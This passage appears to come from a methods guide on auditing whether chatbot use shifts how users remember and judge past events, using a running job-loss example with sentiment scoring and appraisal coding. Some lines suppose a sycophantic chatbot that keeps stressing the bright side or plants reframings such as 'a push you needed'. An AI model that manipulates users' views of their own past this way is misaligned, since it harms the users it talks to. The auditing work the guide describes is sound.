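Suppose 100 users each describe a bad event. Over six months, 60 of them recover by 0.4 and the other 40 don't change, so the true average change is +0.24. If 10% of the recovered users and 50% of the others mention the event again, the auditor will have six pairs showing a rise of 0.4 and 20 showing no change, for an average of about +0.09. If the provider then adds a memory feature that asks every user how they feel about the old event, and they all answer, the average will jump to +0.24 even though the feature didn't change anyone's view of the past.

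The bias could also go the other way, since people like telling stories that turned out well. Research on repeated interviews doesn't settle the direction. *Autobiographical memory stability in the context of the Adult Attachment Interview* (Köber, Facompré and colleagues, 2019) studied 151 people who took the same interview about their childhood at 19 and at 26. Whether a memory came up again depended partly on its valence, how specific it was and how the interviewer asked for it. *Explaining change in content of life narratives over time* (2020) followed 145 people who retold their life stories after four years. But in that study, valence didn't predict which events people left out. They were more likely to leave out recent ones. Neither study involved people choosing what to tell a chatbot.

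An auditor who has only old chat logs can't remove this bias, but can report how many of the events users described came up again. The auditor can also separate the pairs users started from those the chatbot started.

### Asking about the same events on set dates

It is better to ask everyone about the same events on dates fixed in advance, whether or not they still think about them. For *Continuity and Change in the Life Story*, college students wrote accounts of ten key scenes from their lives, then did so again three months and three years later. The set dates are a good model, but the students chose which events to describe. According to Köber and Habermas, they chose the same events only 22.5% of the time after three months and 17.2% after three years. When another team asked women for their earliest memory once a year for four years, 82% named the same event. So a prompt meant to collect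 repeated accounts of an event should name that event.

A request for another account of the event should use neutral words. "Please describe how your job at the firm ended" is better than "Please describe your unfair dismissal", which repeats the January appraisal to the user. The request should also come from outside the chatbot, so that its earlier replies aren't on the screen while the user writes.

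To elicit accounts, the auditor must recruit people beforehand, and some will drop out. Asking people to repeat an account may also change it. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* found that people who recalled the same memories repeatedly described them more consistently and in more detail, with most of the added detail coming in the first three sessions. Asking on two or three dates is probably enough. Spontaneous pairs are still worth collecting because they show what people say in ordinary use, but elicited pairs give a much better estimate of average drift.

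### Stories retold without an AI partner

Hippocorpus, a public dataset from 2020, contains many pairs of accounts of the same event, written on request and without a chatbot. For *Recollection versus Imagination*, Sap, Horvitz and colleagues paid American crowdworkers to write 15 to 25 sentences about a memorable event from the previous six months, along with a short summary. They collected 2,779 of these stories. Some months later, they showed writers their own summaries and asked for the story again, which produced 1,319 retellings. Other people wrote 2,756 invented stories from the same summaries.

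The *Hippocorpus* dataset page on Hugging Face lists an identifier that links each retelling to its original story. An auditor can hide this identifier and count how many pairs the matching software recovers. The dataset's invented stories can serve as false pairs, because they share a topic with a real story but differ in the details. This test is still easier than matching accounts in a real chat history, where one person may describe six arguments with the same boss.

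The retellings were slightly shorter, averaging 297 words instead of 309, and slightly more positive in tone (d = 0.07, a very small effect). An auditor who found a rise in positive tone of that size among chatbot users would therefore have little reason to attribute it to the chatbot.

Hippocorpus is an imperfect comparison, partly because fewer than half of the stories have a retelling. The summaries could also carry the original feeling into the second account. One says that a couple were "overwhelmed by emotions" at the birth of their child. The gap between tellings is also uncertain, since the original paper gives it as two to three months and *Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (Sap, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives three to six. Writers reported both times how long ago the event had happened, so an auditor can estimate the gap for each pair.

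The writers also rated how often they thought or talked about the event. The researchers invited retellings whether or not an event was still on someone's mind, so an auditor could compare drift in often-discussed events with drift in the rest. A large difference would suggest that pairs of accounts that people give unprompted are badly unrepresentative.

### Accounts written outside the chat

Suppose the job-loss user emailed her sister on the evening of the phone call, two days before she told the chatbot. That email is a better baseline than anything in the chat history, because the chatbot can't have influenced it. Diaries, text messages and notes from an intake interview can serve the same purpose, provided that they predate her first conversation about the event. (The auditor should ask whether an AI helped to write them.)

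People write differently to a sister than to a chatbot, so a change between the January email and the July chat may only reflect the change of audience. Comparing the January email with a July email to the same sister avoids this problem. If the writer also blames her own lack of ambition in the July email, she is using that explanation outside the chat.

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) shows how outside records can help identify events that a search of chat history might miss. Pan, who has panic disorder, studied three years of his own ChatGPT use. He searched his history for terms such as "palpitations" and found 87 relevant conversations, containing 3,328 messages. By matching these by event and date with diaries, health records, photographs and accounts from friends or family and professionals, he reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms. ChatGPT played no part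 in 12 of them, so searching the chat history alone could have missed more than a quarter. The dates also helped him distinguish similar episodes.

Pan wrote a sheet for each episode and marked which parts he had added in hindsight and where records were missing. An auditor should do the same, because a diary entry written a week after an event is a different kind of evidence from a message sent during it. Pan didn't score repeated accounts of the same episode, so the study doesn't measure how accounts change over time. He also rebuilt and coded every episode himself, and his co-authors never inspected the private records. In an audit, a second person should independently rebuild a sample of the episodes to check whether both people link the same records.

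## Scoring valence with sentiment analysis

After matching the job-loss user's January and July accounts, an auditor needs to give each one a valence score. Sentiment analysis software rates how positive or negative a text is by counting emotional words, running a classifier trained on labelled examples, or asking a large language model for a rating. On current evidence, language models do best, but even their scores only loosely follow a person's feelings from one occasion to the next. These scores are therefore much better for measuring average drift across many users than for judging a single pair of accounts.

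### The two accounts, scored by hand

Suppose the user wrote this in January:

> My manager let me go by phone this week, with no warning. After four years, I got ten minutes and two months' pay. That's a great way to thank someone. It was unfair and humiliating, and I'm not happy about any of it.

And this in July:

> My manager let me go by phone in January. I had worked there for four years, and the call lasted ten minutes. I got two months' pay. Looking back, I lacked ambition, and losing the job was a push I needed. It still hurts, though part of me is relieved.

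The two accounts in the running example are 40 words each and have valences of -0.6 and -0.2, so a good method should find a rise of about 0.4.

The best-known word-counting program is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which compares each word in a text with fixed lists and reports the percentage of words in each category. *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder* (Himmelstein, Barb and colleagues, 2018) used a version with 642 positive entries and 746 negative ones. Some entries are stems, so "unwelcom*" covers both "unwelcome" and "unwelcoming". Subtracting the negative percentage from the positive one gives a single score.

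A made-up list of seven words shows what can go wrong. The positive words are "great", "thank", "happy" and "relieved", and the negative words are "unfair", "humiliating" and "hurts". By this list, January has three positive words and two negative ones, and July has one of each.

| Counting rule | January | July | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count every listed word | +2.5 | 0 | -2.5 |
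| Count "not happy" as negative | -2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Also ignore the sarcastic "great" and "thank" | -7.5 | 0 | +7.5 |

The plain count gets the direction wrong because it treats the user's sarcasm and her "not happy" as good feeling. Himmelstein and colleagues dropped every memory that contained a negation, which removed only 12 of 5,253. An auditor who did this with chat histories would probably lose many more, and would also lose useful information, because *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, a study of everyday speech, found that people used fewer negations at moments when they felt better.

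Some word lists come with rules for phrases like "not angry", but sarcasm is harder to write rules for. Negation rules also wouldn't catch the most important changes in the July account, "I lacked ambition" and "a push I needed", because neither phrase contains a listed word.

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled. For each new text it gives the probabilities that the label is negative, neutral or positive. In the mindfulness trial by Ye and colleagues, the researchers turned these into a score from 0 to 10 by multiplying the neutral probability by 5 and the positive one by 10. On a scale from -1 to +1, the same rule becomes

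$$\text{valence} = P(\text{positive}) - P(\text{negative})$$

Suppose a classifier gives January an 80% chance of being negative and 5% of being positive, and gives July 45% and 40%. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive produces scores of -0.75 and -0.05. The direction is now right, because a classifier can use the words around "happy" and may have been trained on sarcastic examples. But the probabilities measure confidence in a label rather than strength of feeling, so "I'm a bit annoyed" could score close to -1 because it is clearly negative. July's score is near zero because hurt and relief cancel out, and a bare list of facts would get the same score because it expresses no feeling.

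To score valence with a language model, the auditor writes instructions in ordinary English and the model returns a rating. Current models usually recognise sarcasm and negation, and they can rate hurt and relief separately if the instructions ask for that. They can't reliably tell whether strong words reflect strong feelings. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used an emotional support chatbot for two weeks, and eight described times it misjudged how strongly they felt. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

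An auditor can't mix language-model and dictionary scores within an audit. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared sentiment scores for company texts. Scores from different language models correlated at 0.85 with each other, but their average correlated at only 0.29 with a dictionary score.

### Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest published procedure for scoring feeling in real chats. Anthropic took about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and kept the 131,484 in which people wanted things like personal advice, coaching, counselling or companionship. To analyse tone, it left out role-play and any conversation with fewer than six user messages. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the first three user messages and the last three on a five-point scale from "very negative"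 to "very positive". Anthropic converted the labels to numbers from -1 to +1 and compared the two ratings.

Conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

Anthropic published the full prompt in the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), along with three accuracy tests of 1,000 examples each. The model's label matched the official label for 92.4% of IMDB film reviews, 84.1% of Stanford Sentiment Treebank examples and 67.6% of tweets.

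The tweet result is the weakest of the three but the most relevant to an audit. Someone getting over a bad event may well move from negative to neutral, and only the tweet test measured whether the model could recognise neutral text. The other two tests contain only positive and negative examples, so Anthropic counted every "neutral" rating as positive. The best published result on the tweets was 73.4%, so some of the errors probably come from debatable labels. None of the tests used people's accounts of their own past.

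Anthropic's staff found that most of the disagreements came from a deliberate choice in their prompt. They had told the model to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed, so text expressing peace about death counts as positive. They had also told it to choose "neutral" when the text showed no clear feeling.

That is a sensible way to study the mood of a conversation, but it would miss a lot of drift. If the job-loss user had left out the last sentence of her July account, the rules would have scored the account as neutral despite the self-blame. An auditor should instead ask how the writer feels about the event.

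Five labels are also too few for comparing two accounts. The labels are 0.5 apart, so a user who moves from -0.6 to -0.3 gets "negative" both times and appears not to have changed, while a user who moves from -0.3 to -0.2 appears to have improved by 0.5. These rounding errors would largely cancel in an average over many users, but they can badly distort a single comparison. A scale from 0 to 100, with written descriptions of several points, avoids most of the problem.

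Anthropic compared moments within single conversations, so its results have the same weakness as the text scores in the mindfulness trial. According to a footnote in the study, people may describe their problem at the start and then discuss it in more neutral language. Comparing two matched accounts removes much of this effect, because both passages describe the problem.

The study also had no data on the same people over time. Users in the sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations in any main category, so there would have been few repeated accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the improvements lasted, or whether people felt better at all.

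Much of the procedure is still worth copying. Anthropic published the exact prompt, set a minimum amount of text, and reported the distribution of changes as well as the average. The distribution matters because the average could be near zero even if a group of users were getting much worse.

### How well scores follow one person's feelings

Many validation studies test whether people who write more negatively also feel worse than other people. Language models do well on this test. In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025), scores that models derived from people's narratives correlated with their answers to a depression questionnaire at between 0.56 and 0.78.

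Auditing drift requires knowing whether a person feels worse than usual when she writes more negatively than usual. A method can rank people accurately and still be poor at detecting these changes within one person. Some people always write gloomily, and a score that identified them would look accurate across a group without showing whether any of them had changed.

Several studies have now measured both kinds of accuracy:

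- Vartiainen, Hull and Nook (2026), in *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, ran 13 sentiment tools on messages from 6,229 people in text-based therapy. They compared the scores with questionnaires about depression and anxiety that clients received about every three weeks.
- Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*, of adolescents, used word counts, topics and GPT ratings to predict how 97 teenagers said they felt at the time of writing.
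- Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 people to spend a minute each day describing its most significant event. They averaged ratings from six language models.
- Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, had GPT-5.2 rate daily voice diaries from 279 Korean call centre workers, who also rated their stress from 0 to 10.

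| Study | What the figures mean | Across people | Within one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vartiainen and colleagues | Standardised link between positive language and symptoms | -0.18 to -0.40 | +0.01 to -0.09 |
| Fisher and colleagues | Share of variation in negative feelings that the text explained | 11% to 38% (all entries pooled) | 6% to 11% on average |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Correlation with self-reported negative affectivity | 0.61 | 0.43 |
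| Jeong and colleagues | Extra stress points for each standard deviation of negative emotion | 0.57 | 0.68 |

In the first three studies, the scores were worse at tracking changes within one person than at telling people apart. The therapy results were especially weak, but they probably understate how well the scores would work in an audit. Vartiainen and colleagues averaged the tone of everything a client wrote over about three weeks, whatever the subject, and compared it with general symptoms. They also used a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which only sorted text into positive and negative.

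The diary studies are closer to an audit because people described particular events and reported their feelings on the same day. They also used better models. Ringwald and colleagues' correlation of 0.43 is respectable, though it means that the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the daily ups and downs in what people reported. (The average for all five types of problem they studied was 0.28.)

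Jeong and colleagues got the most encouraging result. Workers' stress ratings were clearly higher on days when their diaries contained more negative emotion than usual. Adding GPT-5.2's ratings to basic information about each person raised the share of variation in stress the team could explain from 13.2% to 30.4%. Adding LIWC scores instead raised it to only 16.9%, though the comparison was somewhat unfair to LIWC because the team had to run it on machine translations into English. The diary prompts also asked people directly about their mood and stress, so the feelings were probably easier to find than in a message about a job application.

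Quan and colleagues' results show how large the errors are for a single account. The chatbot, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, estimated people's feelings from what they told it, and people rated their own feelings before seeing the estimate. The chatbot's valence estimates correlated with the self-ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.32 for dictionary-based scoring. These figures pool 1,093 sessions from 19 people, so they mix both kinds of accuracy. The average error was 1.2 points on a nine-point scale, or 0.3 on a scale from -1 to +1, which is larger than the drift of 0.05 to 0.2 that an audit should plan to detect.

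Accuracy also varies a lot between people. In the study of teenagers, the text explained none of the variation in negative feeling for some and 41% for others. An auditor examining one user's history usually won't know how accurate the scores are for that user. If the user is willing to rate her own feelings on a dozen or so occasions, the auditor can at least check whether the scores rise and fall with her ratings.

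### Feelings then and feelings now

The diary studies all cover recent events. Someone describing an old event may feel differently about it now than they remember feeling at the time, and a sentiment score can blend the two feelings.

In *Remembering past emotions*, Nazareth, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked 17 older Dutch adults to talk about happy and sad memories. After each memory, participants rated how they had felt at the time and how they felt about it now, on a scale from -1 to +1. For sad memories, their ratings averaged 0.41 higher for now than for then.

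Among 17 people, a dictionary-based sentiment score of their words matched how they remembered feeling at the time more closely than how they felt now. A one-point rise in the score went with a rise of 0.70 in the "then" rating and 0.38 in the "now" rating. The gap may be partly due to the wider spread of the "then" ratings, and the sample is small. But it makes sense that someone would still describe a grim event in negative words long after making peace with it.

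If the model scores the user's January feelings from one account and her present feelings from the other, it could easily report an upward drift of 0.4, even if she would have rated each feeling the same way on both dates. The prompt should therefore ask for two ratings of each account, one for how the writer says she felt at the time and one for how she seems to feel about the event as she writes. In the July account, "it still hurts" and "relieved" belong to the second rating. The auditor can then compare each rating with the same rating from the other account, and leave a rating blank where the account doesn't support one.

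### Scoring positive and negative feeling separately

A single valence score also hides how a change came about. Suppose the model rates positive and negative feeling separately from 0 to 1, and valence is the first minus the second. January has 0.1 of positive feeling and 0.7 of negative, which gives -0.6. At least three different Julys would give -0.2:

| | Positive | Negative | Valence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
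| January | 0.1 | 0.7 | -0.6 |
| July, if the hurt has faded | 0.1 | 0.3 | -0.2 |
| July, if relief has joined the hurt | 0.5 | 0.7 | -0.2 |
| July, if some of both has happened | 0.3 | 0.5 | -0.2 |

If the user now feels relief as well as hurt, she is as upset as ever about losing her job but has also found something good in it. A chatbot that kept pointing out the bright side might produce this pattern, and an auditor with only the valence score couldn't distinguish it from her getting over the event.

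Positive and negative feeling do change separately in practice. The therapy clients' language became less negative over time, while its positive content didn't change significantly. Vartiainen and colleagues also found that word-based tools with separate positive and negative lists gave the most consistent results when used to track the same person over time.

A language model can give separate positive and negative scores, so a dictionary isn't required. Blame and control still have to be coded, because a statement like "I lacked ambition" may raise neither score.

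### One frozen model that doesn't know the dates

The auditor should score every account with the same model version, prompt and settings. Jeong and colleagues repeated their scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5.2. The two models ranked people in nearly the same order (r = 0.94), but one gave systematically higher scores. If a newer model rated every text 0.1 higher than an older one, an auditor who scored January's accounts with the old model and July's with the new one would see every user's score rise by 0.1, even if the accounts were unchanged.

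An auditor who scores accounts as they come in, using whichever model is current, may score earlier and later accounts with different models. It is safer to store the texts and score them all together at the end. For an audit that runs for years, a model with downloadable weights is a good choice because the auditor can keep using a copy after the developer replaces it. If the model has to change, the auditor should rescore the old accounts with the new one. Averaging scores from several models, as Ringwald and colleagues did, is fine as long as the same models score every account.

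A frozen model can still give the same text slightly different scores each time. When Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same texts five times, the typical error for negative emotion was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small enough for most purposes, and averaging a few runs makes it smaller.

The model's input also shouldn't reveal which account came first. Stories about losing a job usually end in recovery, so a model given the order may score the later account as happier than its text supports. Quan and colleagues' data show how much errors can differ between estimates made before and after a conversation. Their chatbot made its second estimate with the original story, its first estimate and the whole exchange in its input. People's reported valence rose by 0.53 points on the nine-point scale, but the average errors imply that the chatbot's estimates rose by only about 0.18. For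 arousal, meaning how activated or worked up someone feels, people reported a rise of 0.33, while the average errors imply that the chatbot's estimates fell by about 0.63.

Knowing the order isn't the only possible cause, because the second estimate also drew on much more text than the first. The errors obscured an improvement in valence rather than creating a false one. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a model's errors will cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

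To score blind, the auditor should send each account to the model separately, in random order, without the chatbot's replies or the other account. Anthropic's prompt already did part of this, since it didn't indicate whether the messages to rate came from the beginning or the end. The auditor also needs to mask dates and phrases like "this week" and "in January", and to hide which version of the chatbot the user had been talking to.

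Some clues to the order of the accounts will remain, because phrases like "looking back" and "it still hurts" suggest that time has passed, and removing them would change the account. To check whether these clues matter, the auditor can ask people who haven't seen the originals to guess which of two masked accounts came first. If they are right much more than half the time, the scoring isn't fully blind, and the auditor should report that.

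Finally, the two accounts should be either both typed or both spoken. In *Fabla*, a study of a voice diary app, spoken entries averaged 469 words and typed entries 142, and several LIWC measures differed between them. If the job-loss user typed in January and used voice mode in July, some of the difference between her scores may come from the switch to speech.

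## Coding what the event means to the person

An auditor can use appraisal coding to detect that the user in the job-loss example stops blaming her manager and starts blaming herself, a change that valence scores miss. Language models now code appraisals about as well as human readers who don't know the writer, but those readers' ratings are often far from the writer's own. The codes are therefore better evidence of what the user wrote than of what she believes.

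### Equally negative accounts can mean different things

According to appraisal theory, people's emotions depend on how they judge an event, including whether it helps them, who caused it and whether they can do anything about it. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) illustrates this with a sentence about the death of a tyrant and another about the death of the writer's dog. Readers are likely to infer relief from the first and sadness from the second, although neither names a feeling.

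Blame can differ greatly between emotions that are about equally unpleasant. In scores that Troiano and colleagues reproduce from a 1985 study by the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth, anger, shame and guilt have similar unpleasantness ratings (0.85, 0.73 and 0.60). On the person's own responsibility, anger scores -0.94, and shame and guilt both score 1.31. Someone who moved from anger to guilt about the same event could show little change in valence but a big change in blame.

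People who feel equally bad about an event can also differ in how they see their control over it, its fairness and its consequences. Of two people who feel moderately bad about losing a job, one might say "I couldn't have stopped it, but I'll find something else" and the other "I could have stopped it, and I'll never get another job like that."

### Coding the two job-loss accounts

The table below shows hand-assigned codes for the two 40-word accounts from the previous section. All codes except valence and main cause are ratings from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

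| | January | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valence | -0.6 | -0.2 |
| Main cause she gives | Her manager | Herself |
| Manager's responsibility | 5 | Not stated |
| Her own responsibility | Not stated | 4 |
| Her control over what happened | 1 (implied) | 4 (implied) |
| Fairness | 1 | Not stated |
| Good consequences | 1 | 4 |

An auditor with only a sentiment score would see the first row and probably report an improvement.

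The two responsibility rows also show why the "main cause" code is useful. She discusses her manager's part in January and her own in July, so an auditor who compares accounts only on what both cover can't compare either responsibility rating and would miss the shift in blame. Both accounts give a main cause, so the auditor can compare that. The separate ratings are still worth keeping because the "main cause" code can't represent shared blame.

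Her view of whether the dismissal was fair is harder to code, because she calls it unfair in January and doesn't mention fairness in July. She may have changed her mind, or she may not have thought a request for help with an application was the place to complain. The auditor can report that the complaint is missing from the July account, but not that she has withdrawn it.

Coders could also reasonably disagree about whether she thinks she had control. "I lacked ambition" implies that she could have prevented the dismissal only if she could have been more ambitious. If she sees ambition as a fixed trait, she is blaming herself for something she couldn't help, which is arguably a bleaker judgment.

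### The 21 appraisals in crowd-enVENT

Auditors don't need to invent a list of appraisals. For crowd-enVENT, a public collection of 6,600 short event descriptions, Troiano and colleagues asked English speakers to describe an event that had made them feel a particular emotion. The writers then rated how well 21 statements applied to it, from 1 to 5. The statements fall into four groups:

| What the group covers | The event, as the writer judged it |
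| --- | --- |
| Whether it mattered | Sudden; familiar; predictable; pleasant; unpleasant; important for the writer; needed attention; something the writer tried to shut out |
| Causes and consequences | Caused by the writer; caused by someone else; caused by chance or circumstances; had consequences the writer foresaw; promised good consequences; needed an urgent response |
| Coping | Under the writer's control; under someone else's control; under nobody's control; had consequences the writer could live with; took a lot of effort |
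| Values | Clashed with the writer's standards; broke laws or social norms |

Five readers then rated each of 1,200 descriptions, trying to reconstruct the writer's answers. Readers have to guess at a judgment that the writer can report directly. Most datasets contain only readers' ratings, so researchers can check whether readers agree with each other but not whether they are right.

The list needs two changes before an auditor can use it. First, it needs an item for fairness, which the two items about values don't cover, since a dismissal can be legal and conventional and still seem unfair. Second, it needs items for how the user judges the event now, which is the main concern in an audit of drift. The writers rated how they had judged the event when it happened. In July the user might say that she blamed her manager at the time but blames herself now. As with feelings, the auditor should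 rate the past and present judgments separately, for example by using "Looking back, she thinks her own behaviour caused this" for the present one.

### How close readers and models get to the writer

Even trained coders agree much better on some appraisals than on others. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

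Here $p_o$ is the share of accounts on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both coders find self-blame in 20% of accounts, they will agree on 68% by chance, so agreeing on 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), three coders marked appraisals as present or absent in 1,001 event descriptions. Troiano and colleagues report that the coders' average kappa was 0.89 for pleasantness, 0.63 for the writer's own responsibility, 0.58 for the writer's control and 0.31 for certainty. Responsibility and control are therefore harder to code than pleasantness.

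In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on crowd-enVENT. They first had it rate 108 descriptions five times each. The correlation between runs averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.67 for attention to 0.97 for pleasantness. It was 0.91 for both the writer's responsibility and other people's responsibility.

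GPT-4 then rated all 1,200 descriptions that had human readers. Its typical error against the writers' own ratings was 1.45 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.57 for individual readers. (These are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to big mistakes.)

Neither result is impressive. If the writers' ratings were spread evenly over the five points, someone who answered 3 every time would have an error of 1.41. GPT-4 probably distinguished high ratings from low ones much better than a constant answer would. With the same even spread, a rater who used the whole scale could have an error of 1.45 and still correlate with the writers at about 0.47. But with errors this large, matching a human reader is little evidence of accuracy.

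The descriptions were short, which is part of the trouble. About 800 had 100 characters or fewer, and accuracy improved with length until about 400 to 500 characters. The two job-loss accounts are roughly 220 and 250 characters long.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a better test. In it, 1,000 people in Britain and the US described a recent emotional event, in about 95 words on average, and rated it on 22 statements, including "This situation is fair and deserved." Five strangers rated each of 500 stories. The table gives the typical errors against the writers' ratings, converted to a scale from -1 to +1.

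| Statement about | Strangers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the situation was good | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The writer's responsibility | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Someone else's responsibility | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| The writer's control | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fairness | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

GPT-4's error in the earlier study was also 0.73 on this scale, so a much newer model with much longer stories did no better. The comparison isn't exact because the people and statements differed, but it suggests that the main limit is how much of their judgment people write down. Later models may improve on these figures, but they can't recover a judgment that the writer left out.

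Both models were better at judging how much writers blamed themselves than how much they blamed someone else. GPT-5.2 did worse on blame of someone else than on any other statement. In the job-loss case, an auditor could therefore trust a model's rating of how much the user blames themselves somewhat more than its rating of how much the user blames the manager.

### Why repeatable ratings can be wrong

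Raters can agree with each other and still misjudge the person. Troiano and colleagues describe an old study of facial expressions in which Japanese and American observers agreed with others in their group 79% and 86% of the time, but identified what the person in the picture felt only 57% and 62% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%.

Combining repeated ratings from a model removes random variation but leaves any mistake that the model makes every time. In another test, Ruder and colleagues took the most common of five GPT-4 ratings, and the error fell from 1.61 to 1.12. This drop is surprisingly large, because averaging should have reduced the error only to about 1.56 if the five ratings varied as little as in the repeatability test. Before relying on this method, an auditor should test whether it helps on a sample with users' own ratings.

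A story from Sun and colleagues shows how a plausible reading can be wrong. A man went with his wife to a doctor about pain she had had since a difficult birth six years earlier. They both cried as they went over the birth again, but they left with a promising diagnosis. He said things had gone "pretty much as expected", though he supposed getting a diagnosis after six years was quite surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering as if it were him, wrote that the tears had caught him off guard. Many people would have felt that way, and the model might well give the same answer every time.

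Models also seem to rely more than people do on a typical pattern of appraisals for each emotion. In the 2026 version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), 72 Americans and eight language models rated imagined situations, each labeled with an emotion such as guilt, on 17 appraisals. A simple classifier identified the emotion better from a model's ratings than from people's (F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.80, against 0.26). Ratings from two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, varied least within an emotion. Leaving out the emotion's name reduced the difference between models and people but didn't remove it.

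If a model reads a user's January account as anger and the July account as guilt, it may change its ratings of control, fairness and effort to fit, even where the user didn't mention them, and this could create false drift. A second model wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake, because models from different companies agreed with each other more than groups of people did.

The best check is to ask the user. When Sun and colleagues gave models the writers' own answers to questions such as who was most responsible, the models' appraisal ratings improved, though only by about 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It is simpler to have the user rate the statements herself, after she has written her account, since the questions could change what she writes.

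### Redemption, contamination and agency

Researchers who study life stories also code how a story develops. In a *redemption sequence*, something bad leads to something good, and in a *contamination sequence*, something good turns bad. They code *agency* as the extent to which the teller appears capable and able to affect what happens.

The January account has no redemption sequence, because it starts badly and stays that way. The user doesn't say that the four years of work were good, so the account gives little support for coding contamination, though a coder might see it in the ten-minute call that ended the job. The July account contains a redemption sequence, because losing the job becomes "a push I needed", although it still hurts.

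Neither account shows much agency. In July the benefit comes from something her manager did to her, and all she says about her own character is that she lacked ambition. An auditor who coded redemption but not agency or blame would have two measures suggesting improvement, neither of which would detect the self-blame.

Psychotherapy researchers have a more detailed scheme, the Narrative-Emotion Process Coding System, which Lynne Angus and colleagues developed. Coders divide recorded therapy sessions into one-minute segments and look for signs of three stages:

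- **Problem:** the client repeats a familiar complaint, for example, or describes events without any feeling.
- **Transition:** the client starts to reflect on the event or expresses conflicting feelings about it.
- **Change:** the client reports acting or feeling differently, or reaches a new understanding.

The user's July account has a possible sign of transition in "It still hurts, though part of me is relieved", and a possible sign of change in "a push I needed". Both codes are tentative because a typed message has no pauses or tone of voice. The scheme also wasn't designed to detect a chatbot's influence. If the chatbot had suggested "a push you needed" in March, the July account could still count as a new understanding. An auditor should therefore search the chatbot's earlier replies for the phrase before treating it as the user's own discovery.

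Most research on life narratives has used trained human coders, as *A Comparison of Human Narrative Coding of Redemption and Automated Linguistic Analysis* points out. Language models can do at least some of this work. *American Life Histories* combined human readings and language models to analyse more than 1,400 life stories of older Americans, collected by writers in the 1930s. Under certain conditions, the models' answers to complex questions were indistinguishable from those of human readers, though nobody could check either set of answers with the people in the stories.

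Models may find redemption too often. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that resilience, family and personal growth were the most common themes in language models' summaries of life interviews. This may partly reflect what people said, but models are also known to favour positive endings when they write stories. An auditor can test for this bias by giving the model accounts in which human coders found no redemption and counting how often the model reports it.

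In the same study, all three models were less likely to find self-awareness or personal growth in Black men's interviews when given explicit demographic information. An auditor should leave such details out of the model's input unless the account makes no sense without them.

### Writing a codebook

The auditor should choose the codes before reading any pairs. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), human coders developed 41 initial codes from 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence, then reduced them to 11. Language models produced an average of 3,072 initial codes, ranging from 98 to about 16,000 depending on the settings. With thousands of codes, some would differ between January and July by chance, and an auditor could pick out whichever looked most alarming.

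For most audits, it is probably enough to code the main cause, the person's own responsibility, others' responsibility, control, fairness, good consequences, redemption and agency. The two responsibility ratings need to be separate, partly because a sycophantic chatbot can make people feel more in the right without making them blame anyone else.

Each code needs a definition, examples and a rule for borderline cases. An entry might look like this:

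> **Own responsibility.** How much does the writer now think her own behaviour or character caused the event? A score of 1 means she says it had nothing to do with her, 3 means she says she was partly to blame, and 5 means she says it was entirely her fault. The code is "not stated" if she doesn't discuss her part in it, even if she says she feels ashamed.

Coders should practise on accounts from outside the audit and discuss their disagreements. The coders in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* met in person to do this, and the team refined the guidelines as a result. Skipping the discussions may be costly. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, trained 24 students for a semester to classify evaluative language in TED talks, but had no time for rounds of discussion between annotators. The students didn't reach high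 agreement. None of them was a native English speaker, which may also have contributed. (Their scheme is also called Appraisal theory, but it is a linguistic theory about evaluative wording, so tools built for it won't produce the codes described here.)

Two people should then independently code a random sample of the audit's accounts without knowing their dates. The auditor should report agreement for each code separately, since a high average could hide poor agreement on blame. If the coders can't agree on a code, the auditor should rewrite or drop it before comparing January's accounts with July's.

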